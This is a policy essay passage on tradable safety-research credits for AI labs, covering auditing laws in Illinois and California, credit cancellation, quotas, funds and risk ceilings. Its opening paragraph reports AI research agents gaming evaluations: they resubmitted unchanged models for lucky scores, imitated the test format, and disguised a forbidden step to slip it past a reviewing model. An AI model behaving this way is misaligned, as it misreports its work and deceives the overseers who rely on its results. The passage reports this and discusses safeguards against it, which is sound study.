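Automated research needs checking even before anyone can sell it. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the test format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 flagged methods was the one the researchers reported for a failure.

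That result is reassuring for a laboratory experiment, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A company selling credits would have more reason to, and Italy's self-declared savings show the risk of trusting the seller's description. The experiment's safeguards would be a good starting point for a certifier. The researchers kept one test hidden, made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and had a second AI model compare the description with the code.

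Assessing open-ended research takes human experts, who are scarce. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a careful review took specialists days. The people best able to judge a lab's research may work for its competitors, a conflict of interest that is less of a problem when certifying a boiler.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must examine the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which can't depend on the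 result.

These rules would remove some of the conflicts of interest behind Britain's failed chain of checks, but the developer still hires the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. A credit office would need to see them, because it would have to compare the details of different labs' research.

California has concentrated on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. Under the first, the state's Government Operations Agency will set rules for choosing and regulating these organisations, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

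Both states are therefore creating a profession that a credit scheme would need. But an Illinois auditor has to check whether a lab obeyed the law. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, that includes publishing and following up a plan for catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much safety research the lab did, or whether it equals 40 units done elsewhere.

### Taking credits back

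The certifier would need to decide which errors justify cancelling credits. False usage records clearly would, but a failed experiment might not, because a lab can learn from a method that doesn't work. If the certifier cancelled credits for every disappointing result, labs would choose questions with predictable answers. But if it accepted every failure, it would have to credit negative results as weak as those in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

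Italy's cancellations years after approval show the harm of deciding late. A research office could avoid some of that harm by holding back part of each credit until another team had repeated the result.

The delay would have to be short, though. An inspector can return to a badly insulated wall after five years, but within months a lab may have replaced the model studied in the research. Illinois requires developers to keep their unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterwards. That would preserve evidence of false claims, but it wouldn't help anybody repeat an experiment on a model the lab no longer runs.

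### Minimums, funds and outcome tests

If each lab must do a minimum amount of safety research that it can't trade away, an auditor can check the lab's records without making the hardest comparison, which is how much its research would be worth at another lab. An error in one lab's accounts also doesn't reduce what another lab has to do, as it could if the second lab bought credits from the first. The drawback is that a lab with no talent for safety research must do it anyway.

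A minimum may also leave most of the danger in place if labs keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs that put half of their compute into capability research. Requiring each to put 25% into safety lowers the modelled risk of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. If the labs instead agree on a common pace, the risk falls to 4.1%. The scenario is invented, but the results give reason to doubt that any quota for safety research, tradable or not, could replace limits on the speed of development.

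A common fund would keep the main benefit that outside groups get from trading. Labs could do their own research or pay a fixed sum into the fund, which would give grants to universities and nonprofits. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel proposes a related arrangement in which the government would give tax credits for safety research and redistribute the penalties it collects for non-compliance. A fund needs no exchange rate between one lab's research and another's, because labs contribute money. Its managers could also support work on problems that no lab has a commercial reason to study.

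Somebody would still have to set the price. If paying cost less than doing the research, most labs would pay. Italy's virtual certificates similarly cap what distributors will spend on real ones. Labs choosing to pay would matter less than it does in Italy, since the fund would spend the money on research. But outside groups often can't study a lab's newest models without its help, so the law might have to require labs to provide access as well as payment.

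The third alternative is to test the models and ignore how much research went into them. Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in 2025, so rival labs can cooperate on such a test. A good result doesn't show how much research produced it or who did it, which is an advantage for a regulator who cares about the result but makes the test almost useless for issuing research credits.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* supports paying for results. In its model, subsidies for developers that meet a safety threshold, or penalties for those that miss it, can achieve considerably more than subsidies for safety research. The model assumes someone can certify whether a developer meets the threshold. That may be reasonable for ordinary faults, but nobody can observe rare catastrophes often enough to calculate their rate.

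AI Futures Project would deal with this by averaging the judgements of several outside assessors with the same access as employees. A company might have to keep its estimated risk of existential catastrophe below 1% a month. It could do so by slowing down, withdrawing a suspect model or using a safer design, and the government wouldn't need to convert these measures into units of research. IFP, a US think tank, suggests a looser version in which passing a danger threshold would trigger incentives to move resources into safety research or into wider use of existing AI.

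Risk estimates are easier to dispute than compute records, and companies would put pressure on the assessors. Under a risk ceiling, a government would also still need to know what safety research achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a government can promise both a tight limit on risk and a limit on delay only if it knows the minimum that safety research will achieve, which nobody knows. AI Futures Project adds that a company judged on its risk this month may neglect research that takes years. A common fund could pay for that research without certifying it as equivalent to anything else.
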